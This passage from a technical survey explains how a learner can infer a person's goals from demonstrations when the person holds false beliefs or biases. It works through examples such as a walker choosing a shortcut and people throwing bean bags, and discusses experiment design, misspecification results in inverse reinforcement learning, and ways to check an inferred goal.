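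This advantage depends on the learner having the right kind of model. When the learner assumed that a demonstrator who was still learning the grid already knew it, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4% after 181 attempts. Assuming that a knowledgeable demonstrator was still learning was about as bad. Getting a detail of the model wrong did much less harm. When the demonstrator was halfway along a scale between two learning rules, a learner that assumed any point from the bottom of the scale to 80% of the way up still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. The wrong model did worst on the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people practise before recording them.

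Giles and Chan used only simulated demonstrators that learned by simple rules, and they note that someone still has to check whether people learn this way. The method of Jacq and colleagues (2019) requires less knowledge of the learning rule. According to Giles and Chan, it relies on later actions being better than earlier ones.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what any method could achieve. One of its models assumes only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero with practice. An observer can then find the best action by assuming it is the person's latest one, but cannot recover the rest of the reward function. If someone always picks the same option, that option may be worth 1 and the others nothing, or all the options may be worth the same. Both reward functions are consistent with the same choices,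 so the observer's average error need not shrink, however long it watches.

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other model, the person chooses noisily rationally, with a known β, based on reward estimates that approach the truth over time. The person's mistakes now carry information about every option. If someone chooses three options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and β is 1, the learner takes the logarithm of each share and subtracts the average, which gives rewards of 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. They prove that if the person learns quickly enough, the learner's total error grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of choices, so the average error shrinks. But the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the person's least likely choice. If that probability is 1% instead of 10%, the bound is ten times larger, so the learner takes much longer to understand a careful demonstrator.

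Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran no experiments, and neither of their models allows for a bias that keeps causing losses despite practice. In the first model the average loss disappears, and in the second the person's reward estimates approach the truth, though they keep making random errors. The people in the timing study by Ota and colleagues may have had a lasting bias of this kind, since they still took too much or too little risk after nine days. In an interview with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute, a researcher who uses inverse rational control said that modelling an animal that learns also requires a model of why its particular way of learning is rational. The best overall way to learn is unlikely to be the right model, because the connections between neurons typically receive only local information. Modelling learning therefore replaces an unknown belief with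 an unknown learning rule, and how much this helps depends on whether we know more about how people learn than about what they believe.

### When joint estimation is defensible

A learner should use tasks with known goals if it can get even a few. In the 2018 grid-world comparison by Reddy and colleagues, estimating goals and beliefs jointly beat chance but did much worse than first inferring the beliefs from such tasks. This was true even though the demonstrator's confusion about the buttons was the same everywhere in the grid, which made it one of the easier false beliefs to learn.

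Without such tasks, joint estimation is most convincing when a few numbers can describe everything the person might plausibly believe, and the reward function is too simple to explain their mistakes as preferences. The firefly task comes close to meeting these conditions, but a delivery driver's log doesn't, because a driver may be wrong about any road and may like or dislike any road. Data from outside the log can partly make up for this. For example, researchers could survey drivers on how long they expect each road to take, to measure the prior instead of guessing it.

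It also helps to know whether the person saw the results of their actions. If they did, a model with changing beliefs is a better starting point than one with fixed beliefs, even if its learning rule is only roughly right. If they did not, assuming a fixed belief is reasonable, but the log lacks the changes in behaviour that could reveal that belief.

The learner can also repeat the calculation with different priors and see whether its advice changes. In the walker's case, the better route switched from the shortcut to the main road when the standard deviation of the prior on the walker's belief rose from 10 points to 30. If the learner doesn't know how well local people know the wood, it has no good reason to recommend either route.

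Separating goal from belief matters less if the only aim is to predict what the person will do next. Every pair of reward and belief that fits the walker's log predicts the shortcut on 77% of days, as long as the wood, the road and the walker's beliefs stay the same. The predictions differ once someone puts up a sign with the real figure of 30%. A walker who enjoys the wood will carry on as before, but an over-optimistic one will now value the shortcut at 2.7, against 6 for the road, and take it on about 4% of days.

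## Collecting demonstrations that tell the explanations apart

The sign in the wood is a small experiment. It changes the walker's belief about the shortcut and leaves their goal, the paths and their rationality parameter alone. The table compares it with another possible change and gives the share of days on which each kind of walker would take the shortcut:

| Change | Enjoys the wood | Too optimistic |
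|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77% |
| The main road becomes less tiring (effort penalty of 2, not 3) | 55% | 55% |
| A sign gives the real figure | 77% | 4% |

The easier road changes the walker's behaviour but doesn't help the learner tell the explanations apart, because both predict the same change. After the sign goes up, one walk through the wood shifts the odds by about 22 to 1 towards enjoyment, and one along the road shifts them by about 4 to 1 towards optimism.

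The principle is to hold the goal fixed and change one part of the chain from goal to outcome, choosing a change for which the explanations predict different behavior. The change also has to affect the part it targets. An optimist who doesn't believe the sign will carry on as before and look like someone who enjoys the wood, so it helps to ask the walker what they now think the figure is.

### Simulating the demonstrators first

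With two explanations and one decision, a short calculation shows which change will help. With five or six unknown quantities and noisy movements, it is easier to simulate:

1. Write each explanation as a setting of the same model, with numbers for the goal, the beliefs, the costs and the noise.
2. List the conditions that are affordable, and the number of attempts a person will put up with.
3. Simulate demonstrators whose numbers are known, in those conditions and with that many attempts.
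4. Infer the numbers from the simulated behaviour and compare them with the true ones.
5. Check whether errors in one estimate go with errors in another. If they do, add a condition that affects only one of the two quantities, or measure one of them separately, and return to step 3.
6. Record people only once the simulated numbers come back correctly.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) proposed a systematic version of this check in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, because several combinations of belief, perception and cost can produce indistinguishable behaviour.

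The obstacle has often been computing time, since every guess about a person's parameters requires solving that person's decision problem again. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, avoid this by training a neural network once to output the best action across a wide range of settings. The method is "amortized" because the training takes a lot of computation but each later use takes little. The network learns directly from the loss its own actions incur, so nobody has to work out the best actions beforehand. Training took 10 minutes, and inferring one person's parameters from about 60 attempts took 10 seconds, which makes it practical to simulate hundreds of experiments.

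### Expecting near targets or avoiding long throws

Straub and colleagues study tasks such as throwing a bean bag at a target. The person sees the target's distance imperfectly, combines what they see with the distances they expect, and chooses the throw with the lowest expected cost. If their throws fall short, they may expect near targets and so underestimate the distance to a far one when their view of it is uncertain. Or they may see the distance correctly and throw short because they consider overshooting worse than undershooting, or because long throws are tiring.

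In simulations, these explanations trade off against each other. Straub and colleagues generated 100 data sets for each kind of cost and estimated the distance that each simulated person expected, which ranged from 2 to 5. The typical error (the square root of the reported mean squared error) was about 0.3 when the cost function had no unknown parameters. It rose to about 0.6 when the program also had to estimate the penalty for overshooting, and to about 0.9 when it had to estimate the cost of effort. Giving the program the true cost improved its estimate of the expected distance, and giving it the true expected distance improved its estimate of the cost.

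The formula for the best throw shows where the confusion comes from when the extra cost is effort. Suppose the person weighs the squared miss by q and the squared length of the throw by 1 − q. Apart from a small correction for noise, they aim at

q × (expected distance)^(1 − w) × (distance they see)^w,

where w is the weight they give to what they see. With one quality of view, w is a single number. The learner can estimate it by comparing throws at near and far targets, but q and the expected distance only appear multiplied together. A clearer view raises w and so weakens the influence of the expected distance, while q stays the same.

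Straub and colleagues simulated someone with q = 0.9 who expected a distance of 1.5, give or take 20%. In one condition the person's view was uncertain by 20%, which makes w = 0.5, and in the other by 10%, which makes w = 0.8. Reading the distances as metres, the formula gives these aims for a target that the person sees at 2 metres:

| Person | Aim with the blurred view | Aim with the clear view |
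|---|---|---|
| Expects 1.5 m, saves some effort (q = 0.9) | 1.52 m | 1.65 m |
| Expects 1.2 m, ignores effort (q = 1) | 1.52 m | 1.76 m |
| Expects 4.9 m, hates effort (q = 0.5) | 1.52 m | 1.16 m |

Throws made in the clear view can tell the three people apart, but further throws in the blurred view cannot, because there all three aim at the same place for any given target distance.

The simulated experiment confirmed this. With 45 trials in each view, the program estimated both the expected distance and the effort cost with good precision. With 90 trials in either view alone, the estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated.

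Even so, 45 trials per view is too few to separate all three people clearly. The simulated throws scatter by 17% to 18%, so the difference between two averages of 45 has a standard error of nearly 4%. That is small enough to rule out the person who hates effort, but the 6.5% gap between the other two is less than twice the standard error. Making the views more different would help more than adding trials. If the learner knows the weights, it could estimate the expected distance about 2.6 times as precisely from the same 90 throws by using views uncertain by 5% and 40%.

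This simulation used a penalty for effort. A dislike of overshooting is harder to isolate because it leads people to leave a safety margin that grows with their uncertainty, so a clearer view reduces both the margin and the weight on the expected distance. In the example above, the weight would fall by 60% but the margin by only about 15%, because the throw itself is still noisy. The design should still work, but it would need more trials or a larger contrast between the views.

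Theoretical results support collecting demonstrations at several levels of uncertainty. Xue-Xin Wei and Michael Hahn showed in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* that beliefs and costs can be systematically confounded when the cost function is unknown, and that responses at several noise levels remove this confound. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* reaches a more favorable conclusion about whether such models are identifiable in principle, but also finds that reliable recovery often requires several noise levels.

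### What the design takes for granted about people

The two-view design depends on people relying more on their expectations when they see or hear poorly, which they appear to do. In *Sensory reliability takes priority over the central tendency effect*, people's estimates moved further towards the typical stimulus when they used the less reliable sense, which was hearing for judging space and vision for judging time.

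The design also requires people's expectation to stay the same in both conditions, and the same experiment gives reason for caution about this. When the researchers mixed sounds and images in one session, people did not seem to use one overall average for both. Blurring the target might likewise lead people to form a separate expectation for blurred targets. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* tested the assumption in a different setting, with one task about gains and another about losses. A model with one set of prior beliefs for both tasks beat a model with separate beliefs, as the researchers had predicted. But they estimated that the shared-beliefs model was the better description for only 58% of people in the first block and 69% in the second.

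Some people may not hold separate beliefs and costs, and may instead have learned by trial and error what works. In that case, a new condition will not produce the change that the model predicts. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, tested this with pairs of beliefs and costs for which the same behaviour is optimal. People behaved as though they combined beliefs with costs when they timed an interval, but not when they adapted their movements to rotated visual feedback. A robot operator's task could resemble either of these tasks.

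### Bean bags, pucks and forces

Straub and colleagues also fitted their model to people in three published experiments, comparing seven cost functions for each person. They show one participant from each task in detail:

| Task | What the participant did | What the fit settled |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a bean bag at targets 0.9 to 3.4 m away | Overshot near targets and undershot far ones | Expected distance close to the true average of 2.15 m; a slight advantage for a cost that treats overshoots and undershoots differently |
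| Holding a button to slide a virtual puck 1 to 5 m | Undershot slightly | Almost nothing: the expected distance was very uncertain, and no cost function clearly won |
| Producing forces of 10 to 160 newtons | Came close to the requested force | Absolute error plus effort fitted best, but the expected force depended heavily on which cost function the researchers assumed |

The bean-bag thrower's errors are the easiest to interpret because they change direction. Saving effort would shorten every throw, so it cannot explain why the person threw too far at near targets. Expecting targets near the middle of the range explains both overshooting near targets and undershooting far ones. The puck player undershot only slightly, so there is little error to explain. The force results are a bigger problem for inferring beliefs, because the participant did the task well and the inferred beliefs still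 depended on the assumed cost function.

The same group later fitted the data from all participants in each task together and added experiments on reproducing time intervals and cycled distances (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2025, *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*). Asymmetric costs fitted best in all five tasks, and in four of them the best cost included effort. The researchers report no identifiability problems in general, but the group-level estimates for the force and puck tasks remained wide, and they say adding levels of perceptual uncertainty could resolve this. *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that data with several levels do resolve the confusion between beliefs and effort costs, but gives no figures.

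### Choosing environments for inverse reinforcement learning

In IRL, the environment is the easiest condition for an experimenter to change. Amin and Singh's logarithmic procedure requires complete control over it. For the more realistic case of a fixed list of environments, they show that a greedy method, which always picks the most informative experiment next, is close to the best possible. Other work, such as *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), keeps a single environment and chooses where in it to gather data. This reduces the uncertainty caused by limited data, but not the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data from that environment.

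Recent methods differ in what they count as informative. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the environment in which the learner's present knowledge would serve it worst:

1. Sample reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far.
2. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest average regret over these samples.
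3. Ask for a demonstration in the environment where even this policy has a high regret.

If the learner thinks docks A and B are equally likely goals, the best policy has an average regret of 1/2 when both docks are open. If B is closed, the regret is 0, because sailing to A loses nothing under either goal. The method therefore keeps both docks open.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this in mazes with three goal squares and strips of lava. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the learner had located all the goals and the lava. Demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, because the simulated expert never had a reason to visit the others. Randomly generated mazes also failed to reveal all three goals, and some had no route to any goal.

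The advantage was less consistent in harder simulations. The researchers gave each learner 50 demonstrations and tested the inferred reward in environments it had not seen, on a scale where 100 is expert performance and 0 is random:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopping robot | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Running robot | 35 | 40 | 16 |
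| Swimming robot | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Most of the gain for the two walking robots came from variety. Choosing the environments carefully added nothing beyond that.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in an environment would change if the reward changed slightly. If part of the reward doesn't affect behaviour in that environment, no number of demonstrations there will reveal it. Their learner first visits every environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. They prove that the loss in the worst environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments there are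 to choose from.

Actively choosing among 100 random mazes took 20 demonstrations to reach the performance that visiting the mazes in turn reached after 100 demonstrations. The active version skipped the first phase, which the proof requires but which slowed learning in practice. Active choice did not help in a test where all the environments gave the same information about the reward.

The method often picked mazes that nobody could solve. A noisily rational expert who can't reach any goal wanders without favoring any direction, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat unsolvable mazes as a waste of the expert's time. This is probably right for human demonstrators, because they may give up, test the walls or ask whether there has been a mistake, and the noisily rational model covers none of these responses.

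Both papers search over reward functions alone, use simulated experts, and assume that the expert knows the dynamics of each new environment. That assumption is reasonable when the change is visible, like a wall. But Villin and colleagues suggest varying the mass or friction of objects in a robotics lab, changes an operator can't see. Someone who pushes a block that has become more slippery will use their usual push, the block will slide too far, and the learner will infer that they wanted it there. The lab should therefore let operators get used to each new setting. To infer beliefs as well, the learner would have to pair each candidate reward with a candidate belief, as in the walker's table, and choose the environment where the pairs predict different behavior.

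### Cheaper checks

Sometimes an experimenter can't alter the view or the environment but can still change the controls, ask for more attempts or ask questions. Consider a person who keeps throwing short of a far target:

| Check | Expects nearer targets | Dislikes overshooting | Saves effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same throw | Same shortfall | Same shortfall | Same shortfall |
| Use a bag that is easier to throw | Same shortfall | Smaller, if the throws scatter less | Smaller |
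| Ask how far away the target is | Names too short a distance | Right on average | Right on average |
| Ask which is better, 10 cm too far or 10 cm too short | No preference | Too short | No preference |

**Repeated attempts** expose slips and random choices, which average out. They are simple to collect but take a lot of the person's time. In the earlier cursor example, the person aimed about 4 mm short with a scatter of about 19 mm, so it would take around 100 reaches for the shortfall to stand out at two standard errors. Repetition does not reveal the cause of a steady error. The 90 simulated trials in a single view show this, as does Kleine Buening and colleagues' continuous maze, where the learner that saw only one environment did not improve significantly with more demonstrations.

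**Easier controls or a slower pace** can reveal errors caused by physical limits or lack of time. The player who needs 5 metres to brake may fire the engine at 3 metres either because of a 0.2-second delay or because they think 3 metres is enough. If the whole game runs at half speed, the delay costs only 1 metre, so the slow player fires at 4 metres, while the player with the false belief still fires at 3. A slower pace won't reveal an unusual goal, because someone who likes to brake late can do so at any speed. Each demonstration also takes twice as long, and people may need practice before they behave normally at the new speed. Changing the display, as Reddy did in the second Lunar Lander study, tests whether people misjudge the current situation.

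Asking for **predictions** exposes false beliefs more directly than anything else in the table. At the docks, asking "Where will the left button take you?" separates a person who wants A and knows the controls from one who wants B and has them backwards. The question takes a few seconds, far less time than a set of tasks with known goals. But it may prompt the person to reconsider, and people can't always put into words what guides their actions.

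A person's goal can also bias their predictions. In *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*, people estimated how much energy treadmill routes would take, and gave higher estimates for routes that paid more, even though the payments were assigned at random. An experimenter should therefore ask for predictions before revealing what is at stake, or ask about outcomes the person has no interest in.

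**Judgements of finished attempts** reveal the goal, as the ranked boat trips at the docks did. Judging is quick, but people make mistakes, as the paid workers who ranked games for T-REX did. Judgements also leave out anything the judge doesn't experience. A person watching a long throw doesn't feel how tiring it was, so their ranking will miss the effort, even though avoiding effort is part of their real goal.

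Asking demonstrators how confident they were in an attempt is a poor test for false expectations. People are usually more confident when they are right, but *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, a study at the University of Texas at Austin, suggests that their confidence reflects how clearly they saw something, not what they expected to see. A thrower who expects targets to be near could be confident about every throw that falls short.

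## Testing the model of human error before trusting the inferred goal

Even well-chosen demonstrations mislead a learner that has the wrong model of how the person makes mistakes. Suppose someone regularly walks to one of two cafés. The far one is worth 4 to them, and the near one is worth either 1 or 4, which the learner considers equally likely. The person never looks further ahead than the near café, so they always go there, whatever it is worth.

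A learner that knows the trips carry no information still gives a 50% probability that the near café is worth 1 to the person. A learner that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 calculates that someone who valued the near café at 1 would choose it only 5% of the time, against 50% for someone who valued both cafés equally. It lowers the probability of "worth 1" to 9% after one trip and to less than 0.1% after three.

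*Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true goal, so lower is better. A learner that ignores the trips and keeps its prior has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Averaged over the two possible goals, the noisy-rational learner's log loss is higher, at 1.27 after one trip and 3.53 after three.

### When the wrong model is worse than none

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, made this comparison for many kinds of mistake. They simulated the demonstrators because nobody can look up a real person's reward function, and the biases that affect people's behaviour may also affect what they report about their goals. Each simulated person worked out the value of their options with a Bellman equation in which the researchers had changed one part:

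| Part of the equation | Resulting biases |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Noisy choice, with rationality parameter β |
| Dynamics | Optimism or pessimism; an illusion of control over random events |
| Size of the rewards | A distorted view of gains and losses |
| Sum of present and future reward | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | A short planning horizon; steep discounting; hyperbolic discounting |

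The first tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states could each have one of four reward values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner applied Bayes' rule exactly to recordings of 3, 15 or 30 steps. A learner that never updated its prior would have a log loss of ln 64, or 4.16.

When the learner instead treated the biased demonstrators as noisily rational with β = 10, the harm was much greater than any difference between the biases under the correct model. In some cases the learner would have done better by keeping its prior. The high β probably contributed to this. In the café example, a learner with β = 0.1 has a log loss of only 0.72 after three trips, but it would learn very little from someone who chose well.

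Later work has found similar failures. In the 2026 language-model experiment by Kim and colleagues, the noisy-rational estimator did worse than guessing.

Getting the kind of mistake roughly right removed much of the harm. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still beat the noisy-rational learner. So did a learner that assumed steep discounting when the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

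### How a biased person can reveal more than a rational one

Now suppose the near café is worth either 0 or 1, and the far one is still worth 4. A rational person goes to the far café in both cases, so the trip doesn't reveal the near café's value. A person who sees only as far as the near café stops there if it is worth 1 and walks past if it is worth 0, so a single trip reveals its value. Chan and colleagues observed the same effect in a small grid with holes in the ice. The rational demonstrator always detoured around a hole to reach the larger reward, while one that planned five steps ahead took the smaller reward whenever it was worth anything.

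*Mutual information* puts a number on this. It is the learner's uncertainty about the reward function before it sees the behaviour, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I = H(R) − H(R | behaviour).

H is the entropy, which equals the expected log loss of a learner with the correct model. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit. The rational person's trips leave it at 1, so I = 0, while the short-sighted person's trips reduce it to 0, so I = 1. On average, no inference method can gain more than I bits of information from the behaviour.

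Random error can also make behaviour more informative. Chan and colleagues prove this for a choice between an option worth 0 and an option worth θ, which may be 1, 2, 3 or more. A rational person always takes the option worth θ, whatever θ is. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 95% of the time if θ is 3, so a long enough record of choices identifies θ. But a single choice gives only about 0.07 bits of information about θ if 1 and 3 are the only possibilities.

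In the random environments, every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the person's behaviour revealed more about their goal than a rational person's, given enough data. This comparison of eight biases favours them, because the researchers picked the best strength for each one from the results, and many other strengths made inference worse.

They also simulated a driver who wants to merge into the next lane. The learner knew how far ahead the driver planned and had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up their speed:

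| Planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |
| Prior alone | 1.386 | 25% |

With the longest planning horizon, the driver merged between two cars however heavily they weighted speed, so the learner's estimate of that weight did not change. With the shorter horizons, a driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front.

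Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly so that their demonstrations reveal more. The driving example shows why this could be dangerous outside a simulator. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that the benefit depends on modeling the bias precisely. A person who followed the instruction only half the time would be harder to model than one who had never heard it.

### Which errors in the model are harmless

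In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) judge an inferred reward function by whether it has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| The learner assumes the person is | Right best policies if | Right ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The person behaves exactly as assumed | Never guaranteed |
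| Noisily rational | In every state, the person takes the best action more often than any worse one | The person is noisily rational, with any positive β |

Noisy rationality is the more forgiving assumption. It still recovers the right best policy from someone who errs far more often in fog than in sunshine, as long as the best action remains their most frequent one. The short-sighted café visitor and the person at the docks who has the buttons swapped both fail this condition. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that these results assume unlimited data.

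None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function, and a demonstrator's false belief about the dynamics causes the transition function to be wrong.

That theorem requires the best policies to match exactly, and the two researchers assumed at the time that a slightly wrong transition function would lead to a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that it can lead to a very wrong one. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the person's transition function differs at all from the one the learner assumes, the learner is not guaranteed to get closer than 0.5 to the true reward. The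 same is true if the discount factors differ.

A small example shows how a tiny error can matter so much. A path leads to either a market or a marsh, and a walker believes that each is equally likely. Staying at home is worth 1. A walker who cares about neither place stays at home. So does one who values the market at 100 and the marsh at −100, because they expect going to be worth 0. In reality, the path leads to the market 51% of the time, so going is worth 2 to the second walker, which is more than staying at home. A learner that assumes the walker knows the real figure rules out the second goal, because a person with that goal would have gone. If the values were 1,000 and −1,000, an error of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

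The problem arises because the learner allows any reward function, including ones with enormous rewards and penalties that happen to cancel. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the candidates might avoid the problem, but only if the person's true reward function satisfies the restriction.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They too find a bad worst case. For any recording of continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but leads the learner to a very wrong reward. However,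 that person must depart from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

Their positive result requires that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward numbers, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, this means that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises can't become attractive again as it rises further. In that case,

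expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence.

When the demonstrator has a false belief about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence by a constant times the largest error in the believed probabilities. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the constant is 800. If a person's probabilities for two possible outcomes are each off by one percentage point, the error counts as 0.02 and the bound is 16, too large to be useful in practice. The theorem still shows that the reward error shrinks towards zero as the model improves.

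The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Hong and colleagues simulated grid-world travellers who underestimated how often they would go astray, and Lunar Lander pilots who misjudged the effect of engine power. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a clone on all their games. As they moved the learner's model of the player step by step from near-optimal play to this clone, the error in the inferred reward fell, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

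In the Lunar Lander tests, the only unknown part of the reward was one number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. The reward therefore couldn't contain large stakes that cancel, so the results don't contradict Skalse and Abate. They suggest that a false belief does limited damage when the learner already knows most of the goal. The learner's model also improved by directly using the clone of the people's behaviour, which isn't available for a task that nobody has recorded.

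The two groups disagree about how to measure reward error. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be very close in squared distance and still rank every policy in opposite orders, as when one gives a reward of 0.01 for a place and the other gives −0.01 for the same place. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some new environments would amplify a small reward error, so they give no bound on how badly a machine would perform elsewhere.

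### Learning the bias from data

If a person's bias is unknown, the learner could try to infer it along with the goal. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using demonstrations of several similar tasks. They modeled the demonstrator's planning with deep learning, so they did not have to specify a particular bias.

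In one study, learning the demonstrator's biases had very limited benefit over assuming noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues report that the study attributed this to its neural network, which was more brittle than exact planning. According to Hong and colleagues, the study concluded that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge.

A more reliable network would solve only part of the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a network flexible enough to represent every bias could fit the same behaviour with many different goals. Tasks with known goals would narrow down the possible explanations.

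A short list of biases, each with one or two adjustable numbers, is probably a better starting point than a network. The learner can fit the numbers with much less data, and the results on approximate models suggest that they need not be exactly right. This approach fails if the person's real bias is not on the list, so the learner needs some way to notice this.

### Comparing the learner with its prior

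The first check is whether the learner infers goals better from the person's behaviour than from its prior alone. A researcher gives the person several tasks with known goals and hides those goals from the learner, which infers each one from the person's behaviour. If the learner's average log loss is higher than the prior's, its model of the person is making its inferences worse.

Suppose there are four equally likely goals, so the prior's log loss is ln 4, or 1.39. On four tasks, the learner gives the true goal a probability of 70%, 60%, 50% and 1%. Its average log loss is 1.54, worse than the prior's, even though the goal it ranked highest was correct on three of the four tasks. Counting correct guesses would have hidden the learner's overconfidence on the fourth task. Lowering β would make it less confident, and a different model of the person's mistakes might also correct the fourth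 answer.

Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, because one bad answer dominates the average. Simulated demonstrators can't replace people in this check, because it tests whether the model of human error is right. The recovery checks from the design stage show only that the method works when that model is right.

### Comparing rival explanations on unseen behaviour

The second check compares several models of the person's mistakes on behaviour that the learner has not used for fitting. For example, one model could assume random choice errors, another a short planning horizon, another motor noise and another a false belief about the dynamics. Each gets its own best-fitting reward function:

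1. Set aside some whole tasks before fitting anything.
2. Fit each model to the remaining tasks.
3. For every action in the tasks set aside, record the probability that each model gave it.
4. Average minus the logarithm of these probabilities, and prefer the model with the lowest average.

A difference of 0.06 in log-likelihood per action adds up to 6 over 100 actions, which favours the better model by about 400 to 1. This overstates the evidence if the actions depend on one another. A single bad plan can cause ten wrong steps, so 100 actions from ten plans are closer to ten observations. Setting aside whole tasks for testing prevents a model from scoring well just by having been fitted to the person's earlier actions in the same attempt.

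Including a behaviour clone in the comparison, tested on new attempts at familiar tasks, can show that the learner's list of biases is too short. The clone can pick up any regular pattern in the person's actions, so if it predicts much better than every goal-based model, the person has some systematic habit that none of those models covers.

Often no model is clearly best, as with Straub and colleagues' puck player. In that case, it makes sense to keep all the tied models and choose a next test on which their predictions differ.

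### Predicting behaviour on a new task

Testing on unseen behaviour from familiar tasks can't separate explanations that make the same predictions on those tasks. The person who enjoys the wood and the person who is too optimistic about the shortcut both take the shortcut on 77% of days, so both models have a log loss of 0.54 per day, however many more days we observe. After the sign with the real figure goes up, the optimism model predicts that the walker will take the shortcut on about 4% of days. If the walker keeps taking it on 77% of days, the optimism model's log loss rises to about 2.6 per day, while the other model's stays at 0.54.

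The new task should resemble the ones the machine will face. Skalse and Abate show that even when the machine's model of the person is exactly right, a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment may not give the right best policies once the dynamics change. So if a robot will work on wet floors, at least one test should be on a wet floor, after the demonstrator has had time to get used to it.

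### Why good predictions do not prove the goal right

Skalse and Abate describe a grid where two opposite goals lead to identical behaviour. The ground is slippery, so pressing "right" moves the person straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other three buttons work in the same way. These scores for each movement produce the effect:

| Movement | First reward function | Second reward function |
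|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On slippery ground, pressing "right" is worth 1 under the first function and (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 under the second. Pressing "left" is worth −1 under both, and "up" and "down" are worth 0. Both functions therefore lead to the same predictions, so no amount of data from this grid can distinguish them. But on firm ground, where every press moves the person exactly as intended, a machine would go right if it followed the first function and left if it followed the second.

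If the person knew that the ground had changed, a test on firm ground would show which reward function is correct, except that it could not rule out the sign-flipped reward.

A model of human error can also predict choices poorly and still lead to the right goal. Suppose a person errs 5% of the time on some choices and 40% of the time on others with equal stakes. A single β predicts both rates badly. But the person still chooses the best action most often, so by Skalse and Abate's result on noisy rationality, the inferred reward can still have the same optimal policies as the true one.

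### Asking the person

The last check is to ask the person whether the inferred goal is theirs. At the docks, if one person in ten has the buttons swapped, the learner gives A a 90% probability after three left presses. It then shows the person a picture of the boat at each dock, and they choose B. If people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, the odds go from 9 to 1 for A to about 2 to 1 for B.

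People can judge outcomes more easily than a list of reward weights, so when the goal is complicated, the learner can make a plan for each of its leading candidate goals and ask about the places where the plans differ. It should not say which plan it favours, because some people will agree out of politeness.

A person's answer can still be wrong, because they may misunderstand the question or overlook a cost that they would notice only while doing the task. Chan and colleagues warn that experimenters who are wrong about the biases in people's reports would stay wrong about those people's preferences. But answers and behaviour tend to be wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than more data of either kind.

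### Acting while the goal is still uncertain

Some uncertainty usually remains after all four checks, and a machine that acts only on the most probable goal ignores it. The alternative is to keep several candidates, including candidates from different models of the person's mistakes. The probability of a goal is then

P(R | D) = sum over error models m of P(m | D) × P(R | m, D).

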